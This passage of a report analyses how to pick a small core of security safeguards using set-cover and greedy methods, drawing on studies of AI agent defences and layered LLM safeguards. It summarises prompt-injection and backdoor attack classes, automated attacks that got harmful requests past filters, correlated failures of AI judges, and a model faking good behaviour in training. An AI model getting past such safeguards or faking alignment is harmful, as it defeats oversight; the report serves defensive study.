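The minimum stops extra points from counting once an aspect is covered. This objective is submodular, so the greedy rule is still guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. The budget B is measured in number of practices, though Chouliaras and colleagues note that it could be measured in hours of work instead.

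They then combined their own practices with published lists, for a total of 101 after removing duplicates, and gave all aspects equal importance:

| Practices chosen | Aspects covered |
|---|---|
| 5 | Almost 40% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 24 | 96% |
| 101 | 96% |

The other 77 practices add nothing by this measure, which supports the case for a core. But the first picks cover a smaller share than in the security maps, where system monitoring alone covered 64% of ATT&CK's techniques. This is probably because a single weak link is not enough to cover an aspect here. The objective also counts partial progress, so an early pick can raise the score without bringing any aspect up to the threshold.

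Chouliaras and colleagues describe 24 safeguards as the minimum, but the greedy rule doesn't guarantee the smallest set, and checking every combination took too long on the full list. On smaller problems, they found that the greedy rule rarely missed the best answer, so the true minimum is probably close to 24.

The scores are opinions, but they are fairly stable. Two practitioners gave the same score about 74% of the time. When the team added random errors of up to two points to the scores, the ranking of aspects by total points hardly changed (its average correlation with the original was 0.91). This tests whether small disagreements matter, but it can't show whether the practitioners shared a mistaken view of what a practice achieves.

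The company's 41 in-house practices together covered only 22 of the 29 aspects, so no selection from them could have covered the rest. The team therefore wrote three new practices, which may be the most useful result for security. One addressed vulnerability by requesting a security inspection of the system. The other two addressed slow responses and systems that colleagues could not find.

### Where the maps have holes

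Several surveys look for gaps of this kind in the defences of AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid. Its seven rows are parts of an agent system, from the underlying model through its memory and tools to the outside components it uses. Its four columns represent how long an attack takes to appear: at once, within a session, across several sessions, or through slow drift and hidden triggers.

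Seven of the 28 cells have no defence in the surveyed papers. Chu counts three of them as having documented attacks: slow or hidden attacks through an agent's tools, slow or hidden attacks between cooperating agents, and attacks across sessions through outside components. That count may be too low, because Chu also places six papers, including work on backdoors hidden in models, in another of the seven cells, the one for slow or hidden attacks on the underlying model.

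Coverage of the other 21 cells is weaker than it looks. Chu lists 15 classes of defence and marks the cells that each is supposed to cover. From this list, the greedy rule would first pick interpretability tools, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They are supposed to cover eight cells, more than any other class. Chu warns that these tools do not yet support the analysis of long sequences of actions, and that in practice they cover little beyond immediate attacks. Counting only the cells for immediate attacks would reduce the eight to two. The rule would then pick human review first. It is supposed to cover six cells, but Chu says it gets worse as the number of actions to review grows.

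Better tests would help separate real coverage from claimed coverage, but none of the ten benchmarks in the survey includes attacks that develop across sessions or lie dormant. The grid also has weaknesses, since one person did all the coding and the papers describe published defences rather than what companies actually run. Chu treats every cell count as uncertain by at least one, which matters for cells that contain one attack paper.

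Across the grid, defences are most common against the attacks that researchers have studied most. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which reviewed 274 papers, also found that most defensive work addresses injection attacks. Instructions that spread from one agent to another were among the least covered. A core chosen from published defences is therefore likely to cover prompt injection well, at least on paper, but offer little protection against attacks that are newer or harder to set up in a laboratory.

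Published guidance has gaps too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several cooperating agents. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific remedy.

| Framework | At least moderate guidance | Direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
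| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Department of Defense toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

The leading framework's coverage falls from 65.3% to 14.5%, or 28 threats, if only direct remedies count. The drop is similar to the one in the agent review, although this study measured what documents recommend rather than what works in tests.

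Together, the 16 frameworks give at least moderate guidance on 188 of the 193 threats, or 97%. An organisation that builds its core from one framework inherits that framework's gaps, and even the best one leaves 67 threats with minimal guidance. The supply-chain frameworks also covered much more together than individually. The other five AI threats, which have minimal guidance in all 16 frameworks, are fairly obscure. Three concern particular planning algorithms, one is about exploiting attempts to save computing resources, and one is a category for "other" risks.

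The list of threats should be treated with some caution. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidate threats and had a certified specialist review them before settling on 193. Many of these are plausible scenarios with no known attack. The abstract also states that no framework covers a majority of any category, which cannot be true at the threshold that gives the 65.3% figure, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all threats must cover more than half of at least one category.

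### Official short lists

Governments and expert groups have begun to publish short lists for AI agents. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in Casper and Mindermann (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It sets out ten principles:

- Design and development: least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability.
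- Testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
- Operation and monitoring: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

Each of these broad aims could take several safeguards to achieve. They also overlap in a way the greedy rule would not allow. The closest matches on Google's map for auditability and human oversight are agent observability and agent user control. Both have a gain of zero once agent permissions are in the core, because all three address rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. Under set cover, these two safeguards are redundant, but a log and a human check are valuable when an agent misuses a permission it was meant to have.

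In the executive summary, Casper and Mindermann write that some principles are better established than others, and that systems of several agents and the supply chains behind agents remain subjects of research. An organisation can see from this where the advice is weakest, but not which attacks would remain unaddressed after it followed all ten principles.

NIST took a different approach in the control overlays for AI that it proposed in August 2025. An overlay is a selection of safeguards from SP 800-53, adjusted for a particular use, such as a single AI agent or several agents working together. SP 800-53 doesn't list attacks, so no one can calculate which attacks an overlay leaves uncovered until someone maps it to a list such as ATLAS.

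Outsiders sometimes do this work for an official list. In April 2024, American security agencies and their partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint advice on deploying AI securely. It recommended measures such as strict access controls, isolated environments and outside penetration tests. Nguyen and colleagues compared the advice with the threats they had identified and found no guidance on verifying trust between agents or on attacks that run up the victim's costs. The agencies wrote the advice before multi-agent systems were common, so the gap is understandable, but an organisation that treats the advice as a complete core today could easily overlook the gap.

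A short list of safeguards can include the risks it leaves uncovered without becoming much longer. Chu gives seven sets of safeguards, each for one kind of attack, and notes beside each set what it fails to stop. The set for indirect prompt injection consists of separating instructions from data, filtering tool responses, isolating tools, and asking for confirmation before irreversible actions. Chu lists two remaining risks: attack text that an optimiser has made look natural enough to avoid detection, and instructions that the agent saves in its memory and follows in a later session.

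## Weighing what is left uncovered

Chu lists the attacks that each set of safeguards fails to stop. To decide whether it can accept those attacks, an organisation also needs to estimate how much harm they would do. Coverage doesn't help with this, because it counts every technique equally, however harmful it is.

### Weighted residue and expected loss

The weighted residue of a core is the total weight of the techniques it misses. Suppose each technique's weight is the number of attacks an organisation expects from it in a year, multiplied by the average loss from one such attack. The weighted residue is then the organisation's *expected loss* per year from uncovered techniques. This assumes that every attack by an uncovered technique succeeds, every attack by a covered one fails, and attackers behave the same way whatever the organisation installs. The figure is rough, but it is in money,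 so the organisation can compare it with the price of another safeguard.

In the fourteen-technique example, let a7 and b7 have weight 12 and every other technique weight 1, for a total of 36. One unit of weight stands for a loss of $10,000 a year.

| Core | How chosen | Techniques covered | Weight covered | Weighted residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | Greedy by count | 12 of 14 (86%) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 24 |
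| Z, X | Greedy by weight | 10 of 14 (71%) | 32 of 36 (89%) | 4 |
| P, Q | Optimum | 14 of 14 (100%) | 36 of 36 (100%) | 0 |

The core with 86% coverage leaves 67% of the weight uncovered. The weighted greedy rule starts with Z, the safeguard with the shortest row, because covering a7 and b7 adds 24. P and Q would each add 18, X would add 8 and Y would add 4. The rule picks X second because it still adds 8, while P and Q would now add only 6 each.

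Z and X cover fewer techniques than X and Y, but they reduce the residue's expected loss from $240,000 a year to $40,000. Adding Y would remove the remaining $40,000, so Y is worth having if it costs less than $40,000 a year.

Nobody would know that the heavy weight is exactly 12, so call it w. At the first step X gains 8, P and Q gain 6 + w each, and Z gains 2w. With two picks, the greedy rule behaves as follows:

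| Heavy weight w | Greedy picks | Weight covered |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | X, Y | 86% at w = 1, falling to 75% near 2 |
| Between 2 and 6 | P, Q | 100% |
| Above 6 | Z, X | 83% near 6, rising towards 100% |

Above 6, the exact weight doesn't matter, because the core is the same for a weight of 7 as for 700. An exact solver would choose P and Q at every weight, so the jumps come from the greedy rule. If P and Q together were too expensive, the organisation would have to choose between the pair X and Y, which leaves 2w uncovered, and the pair Z and X, which always leaves 4. It would then only need to know whether w is above 2.

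### Where the weights come from

Frequency is the easiest weight to find data for, but it doesn't measure harm. Forecasts of frequency can also be wrong. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. Omondi found that four of the five known-exploited flaws in the JavaScript data had probabilities above 35%. The fifth had a probability of 4.8%, although CISA had already confirmed that attackers were exploiting it.

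In their risk scores, Rahman and Williams multiply the share of adversaries that use a technique by its severity, which they calculate as

severity = C · e^(−h/8)

Here C is the number of tactics that adversaries pursue alongside the technique, and h is the average, across those tactics, of the share of the technique's users who do *not* pursue the tactic. In the worked example with two criminal groups, running commands through a system's built-in interpreter is accompanied by four tactics, each pursued by half of the technique's users. Its severity is 4 · e^(−0.5/8), or 3.76. Phishing is accompanied by one tactic and has a severity of 1.

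Since h lies between 0 and 1, the exponential changes the result by at most 12%, so severity is close to a plain count of tactics. It measures how versatile a technique is, not how much damage it does. The published risk scores also follow frequency closely. The four surveying techniques in the top ten are used by 42%, 36%, 31% and 29% of adversaries, and their risk scores are 0.40, 0.34, 0.29 and 0.27.

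ATT&CK has a tactic called Impact for techniques that destroy, encrypt or disrupt a victim's data and systems. None of the ten riskiest techniques by this formula belongs to it. An organisation that mainly fears ransomware would set different weights, which could change the safeguard it chooses first. System monitoring addresses the most techniques overall, but only eight of the 13 Impact techniques. Access enforcement (checking that each user may do what they are trying to do) addresses ten, and no safeguard in the map addresses the other three.

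Rahman and Williams acknowledge that one data set may not reflect how often attackers use each technique. They suggest that an organisation use its own records to recalculate the risks to its own assets.

For AI systems, there is less information on which to base weights. The grades in ATLAS (feasible, demonstrated, realized) show whether anyone has demonstrated or used a technique. They don't distinguish a technique that attackers have used once from one they use every day, and a new technique can have a low grade even if it could do great harm. Turning the grades into weights of 1, 2 and 3 assumes that a realized technique matters three times as much as a feasible one, an assumption MITRE never made.

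Experts can score harm directly. Huang and colleagues define four levels, from 0 for minimal harm that is easy to reverse to 3 for consequences such as a prolonged outage or a large-scale loss of integrity. They multiply this level by the feasibility level, also from 0 to 3, and add up the products. But the levels only rank harms. Level 3 counts three times as much as level 1 in the sum, while a prolonged outage might do a thousand times as much harm as a minor disruption. Huang and colleagues call the sum a heuristic summary, not a calibrated measure of risk. Their tests don't show how well people score harm, because they gave every technique a harm level of 2, as public code doesn't reveal how anyone has deployed it.

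Rare catastrophes are the hardest to weight. A hypothetical technique that would cost an organisation $12 million and succeeds about once a century has an expected loss of $120,000 a year, a weight of 12 in the units above. About nine organisations in ten would go a decade without seeing it. Even if 50 years of pooled records from similar organisations showed no cases, the rate could still be as high as 6% a year (with no cases, the usual 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of years). The weight could then be anything from 0 to 72.

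Even a correct average doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A technique that costs $10,000 twelve times a year also has weight 12. A company with $5 million in reserves can probably absorb those losses out of its ordinary income, but the once-a-century attack would bankrupt it. Expected loss is a reasonable guide for an insurer or a large government, which can spread its losses. A smaller organisation also needs to look at the largest single loss it could suffer from the techniques it leaves uncovered.

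### Severity as a tie-breaker

The greedy version of KEVGraph, Omondi's planner for software upgrades, compares upgrades on four criteria in strict order:

1. The number of flaws the upgrade newly fixes.
2. How many of those are on CISA's list of known-exploited flaws.
3. The highest severity score among them.
4. The highest EPSS probability among them.

Each criterion counts only if all the earlier ones tie. An upgrade that fixes three trivial flaws therefore comes before one that fixes two flaws attackers are using.

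In the fourteen-technique example, the same rule picks X and Y no matter how harmful a7 and b7 are, because there is never a tie for first place. Breaking ties by severity amounts to giving the harmful techniques a weight barely above 1.

Omondi scores each plan by how early it fixes the five exploited flaws. Working back from those scores gives the average step at which each plan fixed them:

| Order of upgrades | Average step for the exploited flaws |
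|---|---|
| Solver's plan, sorted to favour exploited flaws | 2 |
| Highest EPSS probability first | 6 |
| Greedy by count, with tie-breaks | 42 |
| Highest severity score first | 123 |

An organisation that adopts every safeguard in the plan ends up with the same coverage in any order, although some orders leave it exposed for longer. If it deliberately stops at a core, the order also determines what stays uncovered.

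Swapping the program's first two criteria would remove most of the problem. The program would then fix exploited flaws first and use the count to choose among the remaining upgrades. This would fix all five exploited flaws in the first four upgrades, as the solver's plan does.

### Mandatory safeguards and minimum coverage

Putting exploited flaws first turns a weight into a requirement. Huang and colleagues build requirements into their assessment of AI systems in another way. For each technique, people divide the relevant ATLAS safeguards into essential ones, which block something the attack needs, and optional ones, which add further protection. Each safeguard has a strength s from 0 to 3. Their rules for how feasible the technique remains reduce to one line:

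feasibility = the largest of 0, 3 − s for each essential safeguard, and 2 − s for each optional one

Because the formula takes the largest value rather than an average, other strong safeguards can't offset a missing essential one. For attacks that copy a model through its public interface, Huang and colleagues suggest treating access control and rate limits as essential and monitoring as optional. If an assessor finds no rate limits, feasibility stays at 3 however good the monitoring is. Counting links gives monitoring a much larger role, as the studies of conventional security showed.

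Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to check that a stronger safeguard never raises the feasibility of any of the 54 techniques they assessed. That guarantees consistent scoring, but an organisation still needs a way to choose a small core. The natural way is to adopt the mandatory safeguards first and fill the remaining places greedily. The greedy picks are then guaranteed to add at least 63% of the coverage that the best choice for those places would add.

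Requiring that a technique be covered is usually better than requiring a particular safeguard. In the fourteen-technique example with two picks, an organisation that must pick Z can cover at most 10 of the 14 techniques, by adding X. If it must instead cover a7 and b7, it can still pick P and Q.

A minimum for every category is a looser requirement. For a small, fixed number of categories, a randomised method from Bajpai and colleagues selects a core that meets at least about 63% of every category's requirement, at an expected cost barely above that of the cheapest core that meets them all in full. Doubling the spending raises the 63% to 86%, and tripling it raises it to 95%. With many categories, the known guarantees allow the cost to grow with the logarithm of the number of categories.

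A 63% guarantee is not much use for a hard requirement. If the core must cover all ten of the worst techniques, a selection that satisfies the guarantee could still leave three uncovered. On a map with a few dozen safeguards, a solver can treat each minimum as a separate constraint and either find a core that meets them all or prove that none exists.

Such proofs of failure would be common if the categories were tactics. In the map that Rahman and Williams used, adopting all 101 useful safeguards would still leave six of ATT&CK's 14 tactics below 80% coverage. The safeguards would cover none of the techniques attackers use to prepare their own resources, and 10 of the 13 techniques under Impact. An organisation would have to set each category's minimum according to what is possible there. It would also have to check which techniques stay uncovered, since the three left under Impact could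 be the ones it fears most.

### Minimising the worst uncovered harm

An organisation that could not survive a single large loss may want to minimise the heaviest weight left uncovered instead of the sum. Reducing the sum can leave the maximum unchanged. When Huang and colleagues strengthened a group of measures in five AI projects, each project's summed score fell by between 7% and 18%, but its highest score for any one technique stayed the same. In KServe, the number of techniques in the upper two feasibility levels stayed at 28 of 54.

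The plain greedy rule is badly suited to this aim. If Z is removed from the fourteen-technique example and a7 and b7 keep their weight of 12, P covers a7 but not b7, and Q covers b7 but not a7. None of P, Q, X and Y reduces the heaviest uncovered weight on its own, so every safeguard has a gain of zero at the first step. The rule then stops with an empty core, although P and Q together would cover everything.

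Greedy selection can do even worse when some safeguards make a little progress than when none make any. Krause, McMahan and colleagues give an example in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* that also applies to safeguards. Suppose there are two hazards and four safeguards. Two strong safeguards each protect fully against a different hazard and do nothing against the other, while two weak ones each give 1% protection against both. The aim is to choose two safeguards so that the less protected hazard has as much protection as possible. Greedy selection picks a weak safeguard first, because either strong one would leave a hazard with no protection. It then picks the other weak one, because a strong one would improve protection against only one hazard. The result is 2% protection, where the two strong safeguards together would give 100%. Weakening the weak safeguards further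 can make the greedy result an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

Krause and colleagues prove that no fast method can avoid this while keeping to k safeguards. Unless P = NP, none can guarantee even a tiny fixed fraction of the best worst-case score. Their algorithm, SATURATE, therefore allows a larger core. It works as follows:

1. Set a target c halfway between the lowest and highest worst-case scores that are still possible.
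2. Give each hazard credit for its protection up to c and nothing beyond that, and average the credits.
3. Run the greedy rule on this average until every hazard reaches c.
4. If that took more than αk safeguards, lower the target. Otherwise keep the core and raise the target. Repeat until the range is small.

The cap in step 2 makes the greedy rule work again because the capped average, unlike the minimum, is submodular. Extra protection for a hazard that has already reached the target adds nothing to the average, so the rule favors safeguards for hazards still below it. Booking.com's scoring formula has a similar cap.

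SATURATE picks a core of at most αk safeguards whose worst-case score is at least as good as that of the best core of k. If all protection scores are whole numbers, α is 1 + ln M, where M is the largest total protection that any one safeguard gives across all hazards. On a map of ones and zeros, M is the number of links in the longest row. If that row has 33 links, α is about 4.5, so matching the best core of five could take up to 22 safeguards. Krause and colleagues also show that, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no fast method can reduce this factor by any fixed percentage.

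In practice they set α to 1, which gives up the guarantee and keeps the core at k. They used SATURATE to choose weather stations from 167 sites in the Pacific Northwest, to make the least certain rainfall estimate as good as possible. It did far better than greedy and, with 30 or more stations, better than a finely tuned search method. The stations it chose for the worst case did about as well on average as stations chosen for the average. *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, reports near-optimal results for placing monitors that detect viruses spreading over a network, even if some monitors fail or attackers tamper with them.

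On a map of ones and zeros, the least-protected technique scores zero until the core covers every technique, so SATURATE needs either graded scores or a short list of the techniques that matter most. For small maps, a simpler procedure also works, which is to list the techniques from heaviest to lightest and use a solver to find how far down the list k safeguards can cover every technique.

If no safeguard covers the heaviest technique, every core has the same worst case, and the organisation has to set that technique aside before it can use either procedure to compare cores. The worst case also does not account for likelihood, so one far-fetched scenario with a very high weight can determine the whole core. And it can make real progress look worthless, as it would in the five AI projects.

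### Choosing a core when the weights are uncertain

If nobody knows the weights, another approach is to choose a core that does well across every plausible set of them. In the fourteen-technique example, suppose that w could be anything from 1 to 12. In the worst case, X and Y cover 33% of the weight (at w = 12), Z and X cover 71% (at w = 1), and P and Q cover everything. Z and X are therefore the safer choice for an organisation that can't afford both P and Q, even though X and Y would be better if all techniques mattered equally.

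For larger problems, *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (Wilder, 2017) treats the choice of core as a game. The planner assigns each possible core a probability of being chosen, and an opponent then picks the least favourable weights from the allowed range. Wilder's fast method guarantees at least (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%, of the best expected result that any choice of probabilities could achieve against such an opponent. A more elaborate version raises this guarantee to nearly 63% for coverage problems.

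Wilder tested the method on advertising budgets, where the rows are channels, the columns are customers and the weights are the profits from each customer. The opponent could cut profits by enough to eliminate those from half of the customers. On invented data, the greedy rule with best-guess profits did about 40% worse in the worst case than a much slower method, while Wilder's method came within 7% of it. On records of Yahoo advertising bids with more than 20 channels, the greedy rule's choices earned nothing in the worst case, and Wilder's method came within 8% of the slower method.

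These tests show that best guesses can fail badly when errors are large and unfavourable. But while the advertiser fears that the customers it reaches are worth less than it thought, a security team fears underestimating the techniques it left out, and that error wouldn't show up in the covered weight alone. Expressing the weights as shares of a fixed total solves this, because giving more weight to the uncovered techniques then leaves less for the covered ones.

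The lottery is also awkward for a company with a single system, which has to pick one core, though a company with many sites could install different cores at different sites. Wilder can turn the lottery into a single core by merging many draws from it, but the guarantee then allows a core dozens of times larger than the original limit.

### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

Huang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for depending on weights that experts assign, because other organisations can't reproduce them. Severity weights may be guesses, but counting all techniques equally is also a guess, and often a worse one. In the fourteen-technique example, an organisation that uses a weight of 12 when the true weight is 1 chooses Z and X and leaves 4 units uncovered, 2 more than if it had chosen X and Y. One that uses a weight of 1 when the true weight is 12 leaves 24 units uncovered,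 20 more than it needed to.

A more modest reply to the sceptic is that coarse bands and hard requirements need less precision than weights do. In the example, tenfold bands of 1, 10 and 100 would give the right greedy core for any weight well above 6. They do worse for intermediate weights. If the true w is 4, the greedy method picks P and Q when it uses that weight. Rounding w up to 10 makes it pick Z and X, which leave 20% of the true weight uncovered, and rounding down to 1 makes it pick X and Y, which leave 40% uncovered.

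Severity bands also can't correct for a poor measure of severity. The standard severity score for software flaws runs from 0 to 10. If an organisation in Omondi's study had required fixes for every flaw scoring above 9, its list would have contained 118 flaws but none of the five that attackers were exploiting, which scored between 5.3 and 8.8. Lowering the threshold to 8 would have expanded the list to 188 flaws, including two of the five. The requirement to fix known-exploited flaws produced a shorter and better targeted list because it was based on what attackers had done. However, CISA can list only flaws that somebody has noticed being exploited. It added one of the five in January 2025, so a plan from the year before would have treated that flaw as ordinary.

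Whether a project meets a hard requirement still depends on judgement in borderline cases. When two people scored 15 security measures in each of two AI projects for Huang and colleagues, they gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases and were within one level in 29. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that differences between assessors won't dominate the results. However, in seven of the 12 disagreements, one person scored the measure as absent and the other did not, so under a pass-or-fail rule they would have disagreed about whether the project met the requirement. Agreement is probably lower about harm that hasn't happened yet, because, unlike these measures, it leaves no evidence in files.

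For contested harm levels, Huang and colleagues recommend recording a range, using its upper end in summaries, and rerunning the calculation with the lower end to see what changes. This advice fits the example, where rounding up had milder consequences than rounding down. The approach works only if assessors leave most techniques in the lower bands. If they move everything to the top band to be safe, all the weights are equal again and the greedy rule selects X and Y again.

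## Safeguards that partly work, and attacks with several steps

The weighted residue is calculated as if covered techniques never succeed. Few tested safeguards for AI agents are that strong, so a more realistic map would include the probability that each safeguard stops each technique it covers. Planners also need to allow for safeguards that miss the same attacks, and for attacks that need several techniques in a row.

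### Probabilities instead of ones

Let p(i, j) be the probability that safeguard i stops an attack that uses technique j. The attack succeeds only if every safeguard in the core misses it. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of that is the product of their miss rates, so for a core S:

weighted residue(S) = Σⱼ w(j) · Πᵢ (1 − p(i, j))

Πᵢ is the product over all safeguards i in S. If every p(i, j) is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same residue as before.

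A safeguard's gain is now the weight it removes from what the core still lets through. A larger core leaves less to remove, so the gain never rises as the core grows. This makes the total weight removed submodular, so the greedy rule still removes at least 63% of the weight that the best core of the same size would remove. As before, there is no such guarantee for the weight that remains.

In the weighted fourteen-technique example, where a7 and b7 have weight 12, suppose that every link works 70% of the time. The gains are then:

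| Step | P | Q | X | Y | Z | Greedy adds | Weight remaining, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 16.8 | Z | 19.2 |
| 2 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 5.6 | 2.8 | – | P | 12.48 |
| 3 | – | 6.72 | 3.64 | 1.82 | – | Q | 5.76 |

With perfect safeguards, the rule picked X second, because Z had already covered a7 and b7. Now Z lets through 30% of the attacks that use them, which leaves a weight of 3.6 on each. P reduces the weight left on a7 and covers six new techniques, and together these are worth more than the eight new techniques that X covers. P is the better second pick if Z stops fewer than five in six of the attacks, and X is better if Z stops more.

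On a yes-or-no map, Z, P and Q cover 100% of the weight. With these probabilities, they leave 16% uncovered. Adopting all five safeguards would still leave 9% uncovered, because only two safeguards work against each technique and each fails to stop it 30% of the time.

The scoring that Chouliaras and colleagues used at Booking.com gives no further credit once an aspect counts as covered. But under the probability model, four independent safeguards that each stop 70% of attacks still let through 0.8%, and a fifth would reduce that further.

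### When safeguards fail together

Two independent 70% safeguards let through 9% of attacks. Suppose instead that in 30% of cases they stand or fall together, perhaps because both read the same text and the same wording misleads them, and that they are independent otherwise. They then let through 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 9%, or 15.3%. The general formula appears in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* For miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of ρ between the failures:

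joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

With ρ = 0.3 this again gives 15.3%. With ρ = 1 it gives 30%, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

Adding safeguards still has diminishing returns when their failures are shared. In any one case, each safeguard either works or fails against a given technique, so every entry in the map is again a one or a zero, and averaging over many cases preserves the diminishing returns. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on how far extra computation can improve security checks, uses this argument for random outcomes in general. The greedy rule therefore keeps its guarantee if it uses the true joint failure rates. If it multiplies separate miss rates instead, it overvalues a second safeguard that fails in the same cases as the first.

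In the example, a correlation of 0.3 between Z and P reduces P's gain at step 2 from 6.72 to 5.96, which is still more than X's 5.6. X becomes the better pick when the correlation is above about 0.44. The choice between a second layer and more breadth therefore depends on a correlation that most organisations have never measured.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run, using 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges.

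| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted if independent | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The result for the two judges corresponds to a correlation of 0.43. Across all six pairs of judges, correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.60. In the fourteen-technique example, a second layer would be better at some of these correlations and breadth would be better at others. Using different vendors didn't solve the problem, because a judge from another company, for which Yang had full records, shared failures with the others about as much as judges from the same company did.

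Yang also found that a safeguard's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but they caught none of the actions that any combination of three judges had missed. Greedy selection based on joint results would give these extra rules a gain of zero.

The evidence that rules and judges fail almost independently is weaker than the table suggests. It rests on seven cases that both missed, and Yang says the data show no detectable correlation but don't establish independence. The developers had also tuned the rules on some of the test cases. On a separate set about cloud systems and identity, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions. On another team's data, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between full dependence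 and independence. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around small open models against an automated attacker. When they attacked six of the safeguards one at a time, 47% of harmful requests got past every one. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through, compared with 65% for the best safeguard alone. The separate tests suggested that adding the other five to the best one would stop a further 17% of requests, but it stopped only about 7%.

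The seventh safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, let through only 3% by itself. Adding the other six reduced this to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but raised the share of harmless requests that went unanswered from 26% to 83%. These harmless requests were written to resemble the harmful ones. A different kind of automated attack got 19% of requests past the classifier, so even its effectiveness depended on the kind of attack.

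Much of the overlap came from the requests themselves, because some are easy to get answered whatever safeguards surround the model. Controlling for this removed 71% of the association within pairs that did not include the classifier. Replacing one filter with a different kind would do little to reduce this part of the overlap. Yang found that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on the measure of difficulty.

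Knowing the correct correlation between each pair of safeguards is not enough to predict how a stack of many safeguards will perform. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* describes two models of repeated checks in which each check succeeds 10% of the time and any two have a correlation of 0.1. In one model, enough checks eventually resolve every case. In the other, 47% of cases stay unresolved however many checks are run, because no check can resolve them.

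The same concern applies to AI systems that check one another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one model writes software, defends it and tests it, all three stages share blind spots. The paper cites an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, produced 48 versions of one program, and many versions failed in the same way.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether methods for making AI systems safe in the first place would fail together. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai check seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. Three methods that are cheap to use (training on human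 ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements) share nearly all their weak points.

A planner could apply set cover to Dung and Mai's table. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, have different weak points, and between them they withstand six of the seven conditions. Only one of the seven proposals withstands the remaining condition, in which a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training. Dung and Mai based these entries on theoretical analysis and call them highly uncertain, so this core of two is a suggestion for research.

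### Covering weaknesses several times within a budget

Zheng and colleagues built layered protection and unreliable safeguards into a planning model. The model treats an attack path as a set of weaknesses that an attacker must exploit to succeed. It gives each path credit for the weaknesses that the chosen safeguards cover, with less credit for each additional weakness. In their tests, a path with three weaknesses got 56% of its full credit when one was covered, 89% when two were covered and 100% when all three were covered. The planner maximises total credit within a budget, and the model can give more credit to more important paths.

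A second version allows for safeguards that fail. The program generates thousands of scenarios, randomly sets which links work in each one, and searches for the plan with the highest average credit. Credit has diminishing returns in each scenario, so the average does too.

Their simpler algorithm uses the cost-adjusted greedy rule with the usual check against the best single safeguard. They cite a guarantee of about 39% of the optimum for it. A slower algorithm starts from every set of three safeguards that fits the budget and completes each one greedily, which raises the guarantee to 63%.

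Real data were scarce, so the researchers invented test cases with help from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. In the main tests of the basic model, with up to 1,000 safeguards, the simpler algorithm came within 2.6% of the optimum wherever they knew it, and never took more than 20 seconds. The slower algorithm failed to finish within an hour once there were 200 safeguards.

Allowing for the chance that safeguards fail changed the plans considerably. In three small cases, half of the 20 weaknesses were ten times as important as the rest, and each link worked half the time. The table shows the average number of chosen safeguards that covered each important weakness.

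| Budget, as a share of the cost of everything | Plan that ignores failure | Plan that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80–0.85 | 1.60–1.70 |
| 50% | 1.35–1.60 | 2.60–3.10 |
| 80% | 2.30–2.80 | 2.70–3.20 |

At the two lower budgets, the plan that allows for failure covers important weaknesses about twice as often. The same preference for a second layer led the greedy rule to pick P after Z. Plans that ignored failure were also erratic in other test cases, where a larger budget sometimes gave less protection once failures were counted.

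The credit formula has a drawback for long paths. Covering one weakness out of five earns only 36% of the credit, although a reliable block on any necessary step would stop the whole attack. Giving credit for further blocks makes sense if the first might fail, but the second version already models failure directly. Using both may therefore count the same doubt twice. (The three small cases avoid this because each path has only one weakness.)

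### Combinations and noisy estimates

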